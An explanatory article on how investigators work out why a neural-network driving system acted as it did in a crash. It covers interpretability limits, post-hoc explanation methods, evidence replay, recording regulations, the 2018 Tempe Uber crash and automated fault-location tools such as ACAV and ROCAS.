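# Explaining a neural network's decision after an accident

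## Why a network's decision cannot be read from its own calculations

A neural network is a computer program that turns numbers into other numbers through a long chain of multiplications and additions. Its developers write a training procedure that adjusts the network's internal numbers over many examples until the outputs suit the task, rather than writing down what it should do in each situation. Carmakers use such networks to recognise vehicles, lane markings and road signs in camera images, and some experimental cars rely on them entirely for steering. When a machine that depends on a network is involved in an accident, investigators have to find out why it behaved as it did. They draw on explainable AI, the field of research into making the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people.

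The question after a collision is often simply why the system did not brake. It arose in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018, when a test car with an automated driving system from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old pedestrian. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published the official account as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's radar first detected the woman about 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to Fortune's report on the findings (2019). The system then changed its classification of her several times and never predicted that she would cross the car's path.

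When a neural network's output contributes to an accident, investigators can have every number the network calculated and still not know why it produced that output. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports preliminary NTSB findings on a crash in Santa Monica, California, in which a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but still hit a student who had got out of a queuing vehicle and crossed the road in front of it. The question there is whether the car could have braked sooner and, if so, why it did not. In other crashes, the software turns out to have played little part. AP's *Fed probe suggests Tesla’s self-driving feature wasn’t to blame in crash* (2026) describes a fatal crash in Katy, Texas, after which the driver told police that the self-driving software was on, but the NTSB found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator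 to full speed.

### How a network computes

The inputs of a network are numbers: the brightness of each pixel in a camera image, for instance, or the speed of an object ahead. The network processes them in units, which researchers also call neurons. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and adds one further number, the bias. It then puts the sum through a fixed function, the activation function, and the result is the unit's activation. One common activation function leaves positive sums as they are and turns negative sums into zero. The units stand in layers, so that the activations of one layer serve as inputs to the next, and the last layer gives the output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, write a small stack of such layers as

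W₂ · σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where h is the list of inputs, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are the biases, and σ is the activation function. Training sets the weights and biases. After that, the same inputs lead through the same arithmetic.

An invented network with three inputs is small enough to work out by hand. Call it the braking example. No car has ever used it. Each of its inputs runs from 0 to 1:

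- p, the confidence of a detector that a pedestrian is ahead
- v, the closing speed between the car and whatever is in front of it
- g, the amount of glare in the camera image

The output is a score s:

s = 2 · max(0, p + v − 1) − max(0, g − 0.5)

The car brakes if s exceeds 0.25. In the formula, "max(0, …)" is the activation function just described. There are two units. The first combines pedestrian confidence and speed, each with a weight of 1, and has a bias of −1. The second takes only glare and has a bias of −0.5. The output layer doubles the first unit's activation and subtracts the second's.

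Suppose that in the accident p was 0.2, v was 0.7 and g was 0.6. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. The pedestrian-and-speed unit adds up 0.2 + 0.7 − 1 = −0.1. The sum is negative, so the activation is 0.
2. The glare unit adds up 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. The sum is positive, so the activation is 0.1.
3. The score is 2 × 0 − 0.1 = −0.1.
4. Since −0.1 does not exceed 0.25, the car does not brake.

Anyone who has the weights and the three inputs can reproduce the result of −0.1, but the calculation does not explain why the car did not brake. An investigator can see that pedestrian confidence and speed together fell short of 1. The calculation does not show why the threshold is 1, or why glare counts against braking when a dazzled human driver would be wise to slow down. If an engineer had chosen those numbers, the investigator could ask the engineer, but in a trained network nobody chose them.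 As Barez and colleagues put it, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about capabilities in general: developers need only design the training process, and in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

The braking example is also much simpler than a real network. It has only five nonzero weights, and its inputs are named. A real network has millions or billions of weights, and reading a billion of them at one per second would take about 32 years. One could print its formula, but nobody could inspect it as one can inspect the line above. A camera network also receives pixel values rather than an input labelled "pedestrian confidence", so whatever represents a pedestrian has to form somewhere between the input and the output.

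### Why the intermediate numbers do not supply a reason

A neural network's size makes its calculations slow to read, but the worse problem is that most of its individual units do not stand for single things. A feature, as researchers use the word, is a pattern inside the network that corresponds to a recognisable concept, and one feature can spread over many units. *Insights on Galaxy Evolution from Interpretable Sparse Feature Networks* (2025), an astronomy paper, gives the example of a network that sorts galaxy images, which may hold the feature "three-armed spiral galaxy" across several units in one or more layers. One unit can also take part in many features, which researchers call polysemanticity, so the paper describes the relation between units and features as many-to-many.

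Suppose a network has two units, and a pedestrian produces the activations (1, 0), a cyclist (0, 1), and a signpost (0.7, 0.7). The two units now represent three features, and neither unit belongs to one feature alone. Later layers can still tell the objects apart if only one is in view. But a pedestrian and a cyclist in view together, each registering at a strength of 0.7, produce the same activations as a signpost. An investigator who finds (0.7, 0.7) in the record cannot tell from those numbers whether the camera recorded a signpost or a pedestrian and a cyclist.

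According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have dimensions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) says this is possible because most features are inactive for most inputs, but that features interfere with one another, which makes the effect of changing one hard to predict. Barez and colleagues still call superposition a hypothesis, and cite work in which units served several features even though there were enough units for each feature to have its own. Researchers have repeatedly observed that single units respond to unrelated things, and this matters more to an accident investigator than the disputed cause. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that attention heads (components that route information between positions in the input) and whole layers are not natural units of meaning either.

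An input's effect also depends on the values of the other inputs, as the braking example shows. The table starts from the input values at the accident and raises pedestrian confidence by 0.1 and speed by 0.2, first separately and then together.

| Case | p | v | g | Pedestrian-and-speed unit | Glare unit | Score s | Brakes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | No |
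| Higher confidence | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | No |
| Higher speed | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | No |
| Both higher | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Yes |

At the lower speed, the extra 0.1 of pedestrian confidence adds nothing to the score. At the higher speed, it adds 0.2 and the car brakes. The weight on p, the pedestrian confidence, is 1 throughout, so it does not show how much that confidence mattered, which depends on the speed, v. One can list all the cases for a network with three inputs, but not for one with a million pixels and many layers.

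An investigator cannot safely assume that a network that usually stops for pedestrians does so because it recognises them, since similar assumptions have often been wrong. Sharkey and colleagues list image networks that identified elephants by the texture of the hide rather than by shape, and fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A small network that learned a form of clock arithmetic used a method based on Fourier transforms, where a person would carry. Two networks may also give the same answer on every test input but compute it differently, one from reliable cues and the other from a shortcut that fails on an unfamiliar road.

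A network's calculations may still be readable in principle. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that both *Open Problems* and *Understanding AI from the Inside* survey, try to recover the computation itself. They have extracted millions of features from large models and traced some of the pathways that connect them. But an analysis may find one pathway that contributed to an output and miss others. Barez and colleagues note that many of the extracted features may play no causal role, and that the work takes a great deal of computing and researchers' time. An investigator may therefore learn something from these methods, but cannot expect them to give a full explanation of the decision.

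### Rules and decision trees

Older kinds of software raise this problem much less. Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, contrast symbolic systems, which work through explicit statements and rules, with networks, whose learned parameters contain no such statements. A decision tree is a simple symbolic system made up of a series of tests, each of which leads to another test or to an action. A tree for the braking task might first test whether pedestrian confidence is at least 0.5. If it isn't, the car carries on. If it is, the tree tests whether the closing speed is at least 0.4, and the car brakes if it is.

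Given the accident's inputs, the tree stops at its first test because 0.2 is less than 0.5, and that is why the car did not brake. Anyone who thinks the 0.5 threshold is reckless knows what to dispute and what to change. In *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, the transport researcher Goodall (2014) wrote that one can trace a tree's logic back over several steps to its source, whereas it can be very difficult to determine how a network arrived at its decision. He thought determining this would be critical after a crash, because without knowing why a vehicle behaved as it did, no one can make sure that it will not do so again. That is slightly too strong, since an engineer can add an emergency rule without understanding the fault it guards against, but a repair made without that understanding may well miss other situations in which the same fault appears.

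Investigators of the Tempe crash could trace part of the Uber system's behaviour to readable rules that its designers had chosen. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, each time the system reclassified the pedestrian, it treated her as a new object and lost the path it had tracked. When it classified her as an unknown object, it assumed she was standing still. In the last second, when hard braking could still have softened the impact, the system held back because of "action suppression", a feature Uber's engineers had added to avoid unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. If a trained network assigned her labels, however, no line of code explains why they kept changing.

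A decision tree with thousands of branches is also hard to understand, and if an algorithm fitted the thresholds to data, the path through the tree shows which tests decided the case but not whether those tests were sensible. Developers use networks, even though they are harder to interpret, because some tasks are hard to write as rules. The standard example is recognising objects in an image. Engineers saw this drawback of networks early on. Karl Iagnemma, who founded the automated-taxi company nuTonomy, described the output of a system that learns driving end to end as "a fairly inscrutable function". His comment appeared in MIT Technology Review's *If a Driverless Car Goes Bad We May Never Know Why*, an article prompted by two early crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot.

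### Four questions inside "why"

People who ask why a car did not brake may want to know what the network responded to, what would have changed the outcome, how training produced the behaviour, or who is responsible. Evidence that answers one of these questions can fail to answer the others.

The question of what the network responded to concerns how the recorded inputs affected its output. In the braking example, only glare moved the score away from zero, so an honest answer names glare. Attribution methods address this question by assigning each input a share in the output. Barez and colleagues stress that these methods identify which inputs mattered but not how the network used them to produce the output.

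The input that lowered the score may not be the one that would have changed the outcome. In the braking example, removing all the glare, so that g is 0, raises the score from −0.1 to 0, which is still below 0.25, so the car still does not brake. If the glare stays as it was and pedestrian confidence rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the score becomes 2 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.3, and the car brakes. An investigator who found that glare had lowered the score might recommend a better sun filter, but that filter would not have prevented this accident. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, also distinguish finding the conditions that reproduce a failure from finding the changes that avoid it, and argue that knowing one does not give you the other.

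Explaining how training produced the behaviour requires looking at the network's past. For a trained version of the braking network, this would mean finding which examples had pushed the glare weight below zero. *D'BEAST* (2026) studies this in a simulated driving agent by searching a log of the agent's bad experiences in training. It examines 47 decisions where the trained agent chose differently from a comparison agent that went on to fail. For each decision, the search found a group of logged bad experiences without which the trained agent would have chosen differently. For 25 of the decisions, removing a single experience was enough to change the choice. Removing the same number of other bad experiences at random never changed it.

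Those results are unusually clean, largely because the agent stores what it learns in a table. Each experience changes only particular entries, so unrelated experiences don't affect a given choice. In a neural network, each training example changes many weights, which many other examples also change. Some methods trace a network's behaviour to its training data, but they don't explain the computation that connects the two.

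Responsibility is a question about people and organisations, and the NTSB's answer for Tempe hardly depended on the software's internal workings. According to Heavy Duty Trucking's summary of the findings, the immediate cause was that the car's operator failed to monitor the road because a mobile phone distracted her throughout the trip. Uber's inadequate risk assessment procedures and ineffective oversight of operators contributed. In Austin, Texas, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent its remote staff a query about whether the bus's signals were active. According to Land Line, an agent wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Analysing the car's weights would not reveal that answer. In other cases, responsibility does depend on the network. Goodall feared that a manufacturer could build in a preference for its own passengers, which would stay hidden in the weights until long-run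 crash statistics revealed it. Legal liability requires standards of duty and fault in addition to any technical finding.

### Explaining a decision after the fact

A network's calculations do not include a reason for its decision, so investigators have to construct an explanation from outside them. An explanation is called post-hoc if it is produced after the event by analysing a network that was not designed to provide one. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) justifies this approach on the practical grounds that nobody can fully verify a system with neural components before it goes into use, so some failures will be unexpected and need explaining when they happen. Many post-hoc methods require only rerunning the system on chosen inputs, without access to the weights, which helps when the network came from a third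 party.

*Vision-Language Cross-Attention for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (2025) argues for having a driving network produce its action and a verbal rationale in the same pass, and claims that this eliminates mismatches between the two. The claim is doubtful because the rationale is also an output of the network and could be wrong about what caused the action. An investigator also has to work with the network that was driving at the time of the crash, even if it was not designed to produce rationales.

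Some post-hoc explanations attribute motives to the vehicle. *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (2025) argues that most explanation methods for driving identify the mechanisms that influence a vehicle's action but leave out the reasons behind it. It proposes a statistical model, built from recorded driving, that describes a vehicle's behaviour in terms of desires and intentions. This may help a passenger or a judge follow what a car was doing, but the desires are part of the observer's model of the car, and the same description could fit two cars whose networks compute quite differently.

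Sensitivity analysis measures how the output changes when the inputs vary. Local sensitivity analysis stays close to one case, such as the moment before a crash, while global sensitivity analysis covers a whole range of conditions and attributes the variation in the output to the inputs and their combinations. For very small changes around one case, it uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each input. The result can depend on how much an input is changed. In the braking example, raising pedestrian confidence from 0.2 to 0.3 leaves the score at −0.1, which makes the input look irrelevant, but raising it to 0.5 makes the car brake. Yaacov and colleagues note that researchers analysing failures use sensitivity analysis to explore conditions close to those of a failing run and identify the region in which the system still fails.

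A surrogate model is a simpler, readable model that imitates the network's outputs, either near one case or everywhere. An early form is rule extraction, which translates what a network has learned into symbolic rules. Goodall recommended it in 2014, but warned that the rules do not represent every decision accurately and that some are too complex to help. Kuznietsov and colleagues count surrogates among the five main uses of explainable AI in automated driving. In the braking example, the rule "brake if pedestrian confidence exceeds 0.475" matches the network exactly when speed and glare are as they were in the accident. But at a speed of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.3, the network brakes, while a car following the rule would drive on.

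## Securing the data, replaying the decision and finding the failed component

Sensitivity analysis and surrogate models both require running the network again on chosen inputs, so investigators first need the same network and the inputs it received. They copy the evidence, then rerun the recorded decision to check that the copy behaves as the vehicle did. Next, they find out which part of the driving system failed. If it was an ordinary programmed rule or a worn brake, they don't need to explain the network's decision.

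### Preserving the evidence

Some evidence disappears quickly. A vehicle that stays switched on can overwrite its own recordings, and a routine update can replace the software that was driving. Investigators should disconnect the vehicle from its maker's update service, copy its storage and work only on the copies. For each file they should also compute a hash, a short code derived from the file's contents that will almost certainly change if anybody alters the file. A complete copy contains:

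- The raw sensor data, with time stamps. The Tempe car carried eleven cameras, eight radars and a lidar unit, which measures distance by laser, according to the NTSB. A compressed video is a poor substitute, because compression changes the pixel values.
- The preprocessing, meaning the program that crops, scales and combines the sensor data before they reach the network.
- The exact weights and software version. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* on the Tempe crash identifies the release as 2018.071.3p1.
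- The internal state left over from earlier moments. A tracker that has followed an object for three seconds may treat the next image differently from one that has only just started.
- The random seeds, which are the starting numbers from which a program generates its random choices.
- The hardware and its settings, since two processors can round the same sum differently.
- The logged intermediate outputs: the objects the system detected, the paths it predicted for them and the course it planned.

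The intermediate outputs take up little storage space. *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024), a method for analysing simulated crashes, used about 30 MB on average to store a 30-second run.

*Towards Safe, Explainable, and Regulated Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) proposed that a vehicle should also store an explanation with each action and an estimate of the remaining risk. The paper illustrates the idea with an invented collision between two cars turning left at a junction, where there may be no witnesses, but does not test it. Such an explanation would at least be recorded when the decision was made, but the software under investigation would have produced it, so investigators would still need the raw data to check it.

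### Replaying the decision

Replay means running the recorded inputs through the same version of the network to reproduce its output. The investigator loads the preserved weights, restores the internal state from shortly before the accident, feeds in the recorded data in their original order and timing, and compares the new outputs with the logged ones. Trying this first on an uneventful stretch of the drive makes sense because a mismatch is easier to trace there.

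Ideally, the replayed output matches the logged output to the last digit. If the equipment cannot reproduce outputs exactly, investigators have to decide beforehand how large a difference they will accept. They can set this limit by running the same replay many times and measuring how much the outputs vary. The logged output should fall within that range, and the range should be much smaller than the distance between the score and the threshold for action.

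Producing the same action is not enough to show that a replay is accurate. In the braking example, the score was −0.1 and the threshold 0.25. A replayed score of −0.1000002 would raise no doubts, but −0.3 would, even though the car would not brake at that score either. With the other inputs unchanged, −0.3 is the score for a glare of 0.8 rather than 0.6, so the replay may have brightened the image twice.

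Reruns can differ even when every file is correct. Computers keep a limited number of digits, and because they round after each addition, the result can depend on the order in which they add. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 0.250, 0.0004 and 0.0004:

1. If it starts with the large number, 0.250 + 0.0004 = 0.2504, which rounds to 0.250. Adding the second 0.0004 gives 0.250 again.
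2. If it starts with the small numbers, 0.0004 + 0.0004 = 0.0008. Then 0.250 + 0.0008 = 0.2508, which rounds to 0.251.

If this sum were the score in the braking example, the car would brake in the second case but not in the first, because only 0.251 exceeds 0.25. Real processors often keep about seven digits, so the differences are far smaller. Many networks use 16-bit numbers, which keep only about three digits, although the hardware usually adds them more precisely. Graphics processors divide a long sum among many parallel units, and the order in which they combine the partial sums can vary from run to run.

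Timing can also cause differences. The parts of a driving system run in parallel and read whatever message arrived last, so a delay of a few milliseconds can leave the planner using an older list of objects. Feng and colleagues found that even two simulated runs with the same set-up may differ. Their method treats the differences in the first few seconds as ordinary noise and looks for a sudden increase above that level.

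Small differences matter more if the simulated car is free to react. If it brakes slightly earlier than the real one did, its next camera image is different, and the two runs drift apart. Feeding the networks the fixed recording avoids this. ROCAS instead rebuilds the scene in a simulator from the recorded positions of the vehicles, so the networks receive artificial images. A matching crash shows that the reconstruction is good, but not that the networks received the original inputs.

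If the replay fails, something on the list above is probably missing or wrong. Investigators need to find the problem before going further, because any explanation computed from a faulty copy would be about a different decision.

### When inputs are missing or the maker withholds the network

An investigator can sometimes reach a conclusion even when an input is missing. Suppose the glare reading in the braking example is lost, but the investigator knows that pedestrian confidence was 0.2 and speed was 0.7. The pedestrian-and-speed unit then gives 0, and glare can only lower the score, so no glare value could have made the car brake.

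If the pedestrian confidence is lost instead, the investigator can still infer that it was at most 0.475, the braking point given earlier for the recorded speed and glare, because the car did not brake. The investigator can infer almost nothing about a lost speed reading this way, because the lack of braking rules out only speeds above 0.975.

For a large network, investigators can rarely calculate such limits exactly. They can instead try many plausible values for the missing input, run the network on each and report how often the outcome changes. If it never changes, the missing input probably did not matter, although an untried value could still have changed the outcome.

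When the maker does not share the network, investigators depend on what the maker is willing to run for them. In the Tempe case, Uber gave the NTSB an extensive set of data and, on request, a playback of what the sensors had recorded. The investigators compared the car's movements in these data with those stored in Volvo's control modules, which covered between 8 and 15 seconds around the impact. The two sources agreed, which was a useful check on the speeds. However, the Volvo modules did not record how Uber's software had classified the pedestrian, so investigators had only Uber's data for the timeline of classifications.

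Uber also ran the crash data through its software from September 2018, about six months after the crash. According to the NTSB, the company reported that this version classified the pedestrian correctly about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, and would have begun braking more than 4 seconds before impact. This was not a replay in the sense used here, because the software was a different version. The result suggests that the later software would have handled the situation, although Uber had an interest in that answer. Uber had also changed several things at once, so the result does not show which change made the difference.

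Physical tests don't require access to the code. In one cited by the NTSB, the British vehicle-testing organisation Thatcham Research recreated the Tempe conditions on a closed course, using a standard Volvo of the same model and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. Volvo's own emergency braking either avoided the dummy or greatly reduced the impact speed. Uber had switched that system off during automated driving, so the test examined a missing safeguard rather than the software in control.

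Feng and colleagues used simulated crashes partly because companies usually treat data from real ones as proprietary. A court can order a company to hand over such data, and in *Benavides v. Tesla* the parties argued over the crash data.

### What the rules require makers to record and report

At the time of the Tempe crash, US federal policy listed data recording among twelve safety elements for automated driving, but the NTSB notes that developers did not have to follow the policy. Binding rules mostly cover simpler data. An event data recorder (EDR) stores a few seconds of information around a crash, such as speed, braking and accelerator position. US regulations (49 CFR Part 563) prescribe its contents if a carmaker chooses to fit one. In December 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, adopted a rule that lengthens the required pre-crash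 record from 5 seconds to 20 and raises the rate from two readings a second to ten, with time for carmakers to comply. In the EU, all new cars have had to carry an EDR since July 2024, and UN Regulation No. 160 sets technical requirements for it. The required data do not include camera images or lists of detected objects, so an EDR can show that a car did not brake but not what its software had detected.

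UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's constant attention. It requires a separate recorder, called the data storage system for automated driving. The recorder stores when the system switched on or off, asked the driver to take over, began an emergency manoeuvre or detected a collision. It must also be possible to tell which software version was running. Investigators can use the record to establish whether the person or the system was driving, but it does not contain the sensor data they would need to replay the system's decision.

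Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving or driver assistance system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand. These reports alert the regulator to a crash but do not include a copy of the network.

IEEE 7001, a voluntary engineering standard published in 2021, treats incident investigators as a group with its own needs and defines levels of transparency towards them from 0 to 5. The higher levels require a record of the system's decisions and the reasons for them, as well as its inputs and outputs. A maker has to meet a given level only if a contract, customer or regulator requires it.

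The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes explanations for people using a system during a flight from those for developers and investigators afterwards. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA asks applicants to record the data needed to explain the system's behaviour after operation, and to provide a way to retrieve it. The paper is guidance and covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. In November 2025 EASA proposed more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.

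Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The article leaves most of the log's contents open, so a compliant log could still be useless for replaying a decision. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of becoming aware of it, within 10 days if someone has died, and sooner in some other cases. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, so a repair made soon after an accident could break the law.

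The high-risk duties do not apply yet. As The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists separately, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 is in another chapter of the Act, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before those dates.

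Even then, neither article will apply directly to type-approved cars or civil aircraft, because Article 2(2) exempts AI in these products from most of the Act. Instead, the Commission has to take the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new vehicle and aviation rules. Those requirements include logging under Article 12, but not incident reporting under Article 73.

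### Finding the component that failed

Many automated driving systems consist of modules that pass messages along a chain. *ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual arrangement. A perception module turns sensor data into a list of objects, and a prediction module estimates where each object will go. A planning module then chooses a course and speed, and a control module converts these into steering, throttle and brake commands.

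Investigators can work backwards along this chain. They compare the car's movement with the plan, the plan with the predicted paths, the predicted paths with what the other road users did, and the list of objects with the recorded scene. They first suspect the earliest module that produced a wrong output from adequate input. To test this, they can replace that module's output with the correct one and rerun the later modules.

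In the braking example, pedestrian confidence comes from a detector. If the camera images plainly show a pedestrian, the investigator can replace the detector's 0.2 with, say, 0.9. The score becomes 2 × (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) − 0.1 = 1.1, and the car brakes. The detector's low confidence is then the first thing to explain, because the braking network only passed the error on.

After finding the first error, investigators should keep checking the rest of the chain, because later components may also need correcting. A well-designed system tolerates some mistakes. For example, its planner could slow the car whenever the object ahead is unclear.

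The method needs messages to compare. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts modular systems with end-to-end ones, in which a single neural network turns sensor data into driving commands. Such a network may log nothing between the camera image and the steering command.

### The Tempe crash second by second

The NTSB used Uber's data to build a timeline of what the software calculated about the pedestrian, who was pushing a bicycle across the road from left to right. The table lists the main entries. "Other" was the software's label for an unknown object.

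| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path | What the system did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None | Estimated her speed |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Stationary | Treated her as a new object |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | Had no path history after the change |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Continued |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternated between vehicle and other | Alternated between stationary and along the next lane | Continued |
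| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Had no path history after the change |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Continued |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognised an emergency and held back braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
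| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | The operator took the steering wheel |

The car slowed slightly before the final second for a right turn on its route, not because of the pedestrian.

The wrong classifications only partly explain why the software failed to predict her path. It predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal assigned to each class, such as following the lane. It discarded the past positions whenever the label changed, so it treated her as either stationary or, once a label had lasted long enough, travelling along the next lane, when she was actually crossing the road. If it had kept her earlier positions, it would have had evidence that she was crossing, even if it never classified her as a pedestrian. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep past positions when the label changes.

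The software was also not designed to assign a goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted her crossing from her measured movement, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, which it never did. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators told the NTSB that they occasionally met people crossing between junctions.

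Two further rules delayed the braking. The software defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required deceleration of more than 7 m/s², or a change in deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. Action suppression then held back the brakes for one second, partly to give the operator time to take over. If the car still could not avoid the collision within these limits after that second, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. It was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the impact.

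A rough calculation from these figures suggests that the car would have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39 if it had started braking 1.2 seconds before the original time of impact, with deceleration building up at the limit of 5 m/s³. Uber raised that limit to 20 m/s³ after the crash, according to the NTSB. With the higher limit and the same maximum deceleration, the speed at impact would have been about 23 mph. Removing the one-second delay alone would therefore have helped only a little, and predicting her path earlier would have helped much more.

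The first published account was less precise than the final report. KQED's *Uber self driving car had disabled emergency brake system before fatal crash* reported from the preliminary findings that the sensors had detected the pedestrian roughly six seconds before impact. ISHN's *Self-driving Uber had six seconds to avoid fatal collision* said the software determined that emergency braking was needed 1.3 seconds before impact, against 1.2 in the final report. It also repeated Uber's statement that emergency braking was not enabled under computer control. The final report gave the exact rules, which allowed braking of up to 7 m/s² if it could still prevent the collision.

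Investigators established all of this without explaining a neural network. The system's logs showed the changing labels and the times. The design description gave the rules on path history, crossing pedestrians and braking. Cabin video and phone records showed that the operator had been streaming a television programme and looked down about six seconds before the crash. Only the label changes remained unexplained, and explaining them would have required analysing the classifier.

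### Automated fault location

Analysing a crash by hand, as the NTSB did, takes time, and developers who test their systems in simulators produce far more crashes than people can examine. Researchers have therefore tried to automate the search for the failed module. ACAV and ROCAS both analyse the messages between modules, mainly in Apollo, an open driving system from the Chinese company Baidu.

ACAV first shortens the recording. It divides the drive into frames of 0.08 seconds, groups similar frames into segments, and discards segments in which little relevant happens, for instance because no other vehicle is near. Sun and colleagues used this method to remove about 62 per cent of the recorded time before the accidents while keeping 94 per cent of the frames they considered critical. Keeping only the last 8 seconds removed about 54 per cent of the time and kept 83 per cent of the critical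 frames.

Next, ACAV flags frames in which the car broke a safety rule taken from California's traffic laws and driver's handbook, such as deciding to overtake at a junction. For these frames it draws a graph with time on one axis and distance along the planned course on the other. The car's plan is a curve, and each other road user is a block covering the stretch and the time in which that road user is in the way. ACAV draws one set of blocks from the car's predictions and another from what the road users did later in the recording. It then makes a series of checks:

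1. If the software had marked the other road user as one to ignore, the cause is a wrong priority.
2. If the plan avoids the predicted block but hits the real one, the cause is a wrong path prediction.
3. If the predictions were right but the plan hits a block near a risky choice, such as overtaking, the cause is that choice.
4. If the choice was reasonable but the plan still hits a block, the cause is the planned speed.
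5. If the plan was free of collisions but the car did not follow it, the cause is a loss of control.

In one simulated crash, the car overtook a vehicle at a junction because the software had failed to predict the path of a second vehicle. By the time the software predicted that path correctly, the car was travelling at 39 km/h and was less than 14 metres from the second vehicle. The software then decided to give way, but the car had no room left to do so.

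Sun and colleagues applied ACAV to 110 simulated accidents and found causes in 103. The other seven were minor scrapes. The researchers checked the results by replaying the accidents themselves, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with causes known in advance. Loss of control, one of the five causes, is also not very informative in this test, because every accident took place in rain or snow and ACAV reported a loss of control in all 103.

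A second test is more convincing because the researchers knew the right answer. They built eight faults into Apollo, such as a command to ignore every other vehicle, and collected 1,206 accident recordings. ACAV was correct in 96 per cent of the recordings from versions with prediction faults and 86 per cent of those from versions with planning faults. However, the researchers counted an event as the main cause if it lasted much longer than the others, even though a brief error can be decisive. They also acknowledge that the faults do not reflect real ones.

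None of the five causes that ACAV can report is a perception fault. In the Tempe crash, ACAV could perhaps have reported a wrong path prediction, but it has no category for the changing labels that led to that prediction. A failure to detect an object at all would be even harder to diagnose, because ACAV works only from the car's own recording.

ROCAS, the other method, takes a crash reconstructed in a simulator and looks for a small change to the scene that prevents it. It then compares the messages in the crash with those in the harmless run, scoring each pair from 0 (identical) to 1 (entirely different). If two messages have four simple entries each and differ in one, the score is 0.25. ROCAS looks for the moment when each message channel's score suddenly rises, traces these rises back from the control commands, and selects the module where the first rise in that chain appeared.

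Finally, it searches for a small change to that module's settings that also prevents the crash. Apollo has 1,114 settings, including 222 for planning and 171 for perception, so choosing the module first saves a lot of work. A search through all the modules failed to find a responsible setting within 12 hours.

Feng and colleagues describe a case in which LAV, a research system, stopped a car without reason in a roundabout. A red truck ahead looked so much like a red traffic light that a network estimated the probability that braking was necessary at around 0.2. This was above the braking threshold of 0.1, so the car stopped. Removing the truck prevented the stop, as did raising the threshold to 0.5, but raising the speed limit did not.

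In a test on 144 simulated accidents of 12 types, ROCAS identified a responsible setting for 10 types. The other two were collisions from the side or rear, and collisions with kerbs or plants when the car had no feasible route. In both, the driving system lacked a function that no setting could supply. Three of the types account for 116 of the accidents, so the test was less varied than the total suggests.

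Changing a setting can prevent an accident even if that setting was not what was wrong. In another type of accident, LAV stopped for a traffic light that was not meant for it, and ROCAS prevented this by raising the braking threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. With a threshold that high, the car might also drive through a red light meant for it. Feng and colleagues tested the changed settings on 200 slightly altered runs, and the cars completed more of their journeys than before. But they say a person still has to examine how the system uses the setting to understand the accident. Neither change to the threshold explains why the network's output rose in response to a red truck.

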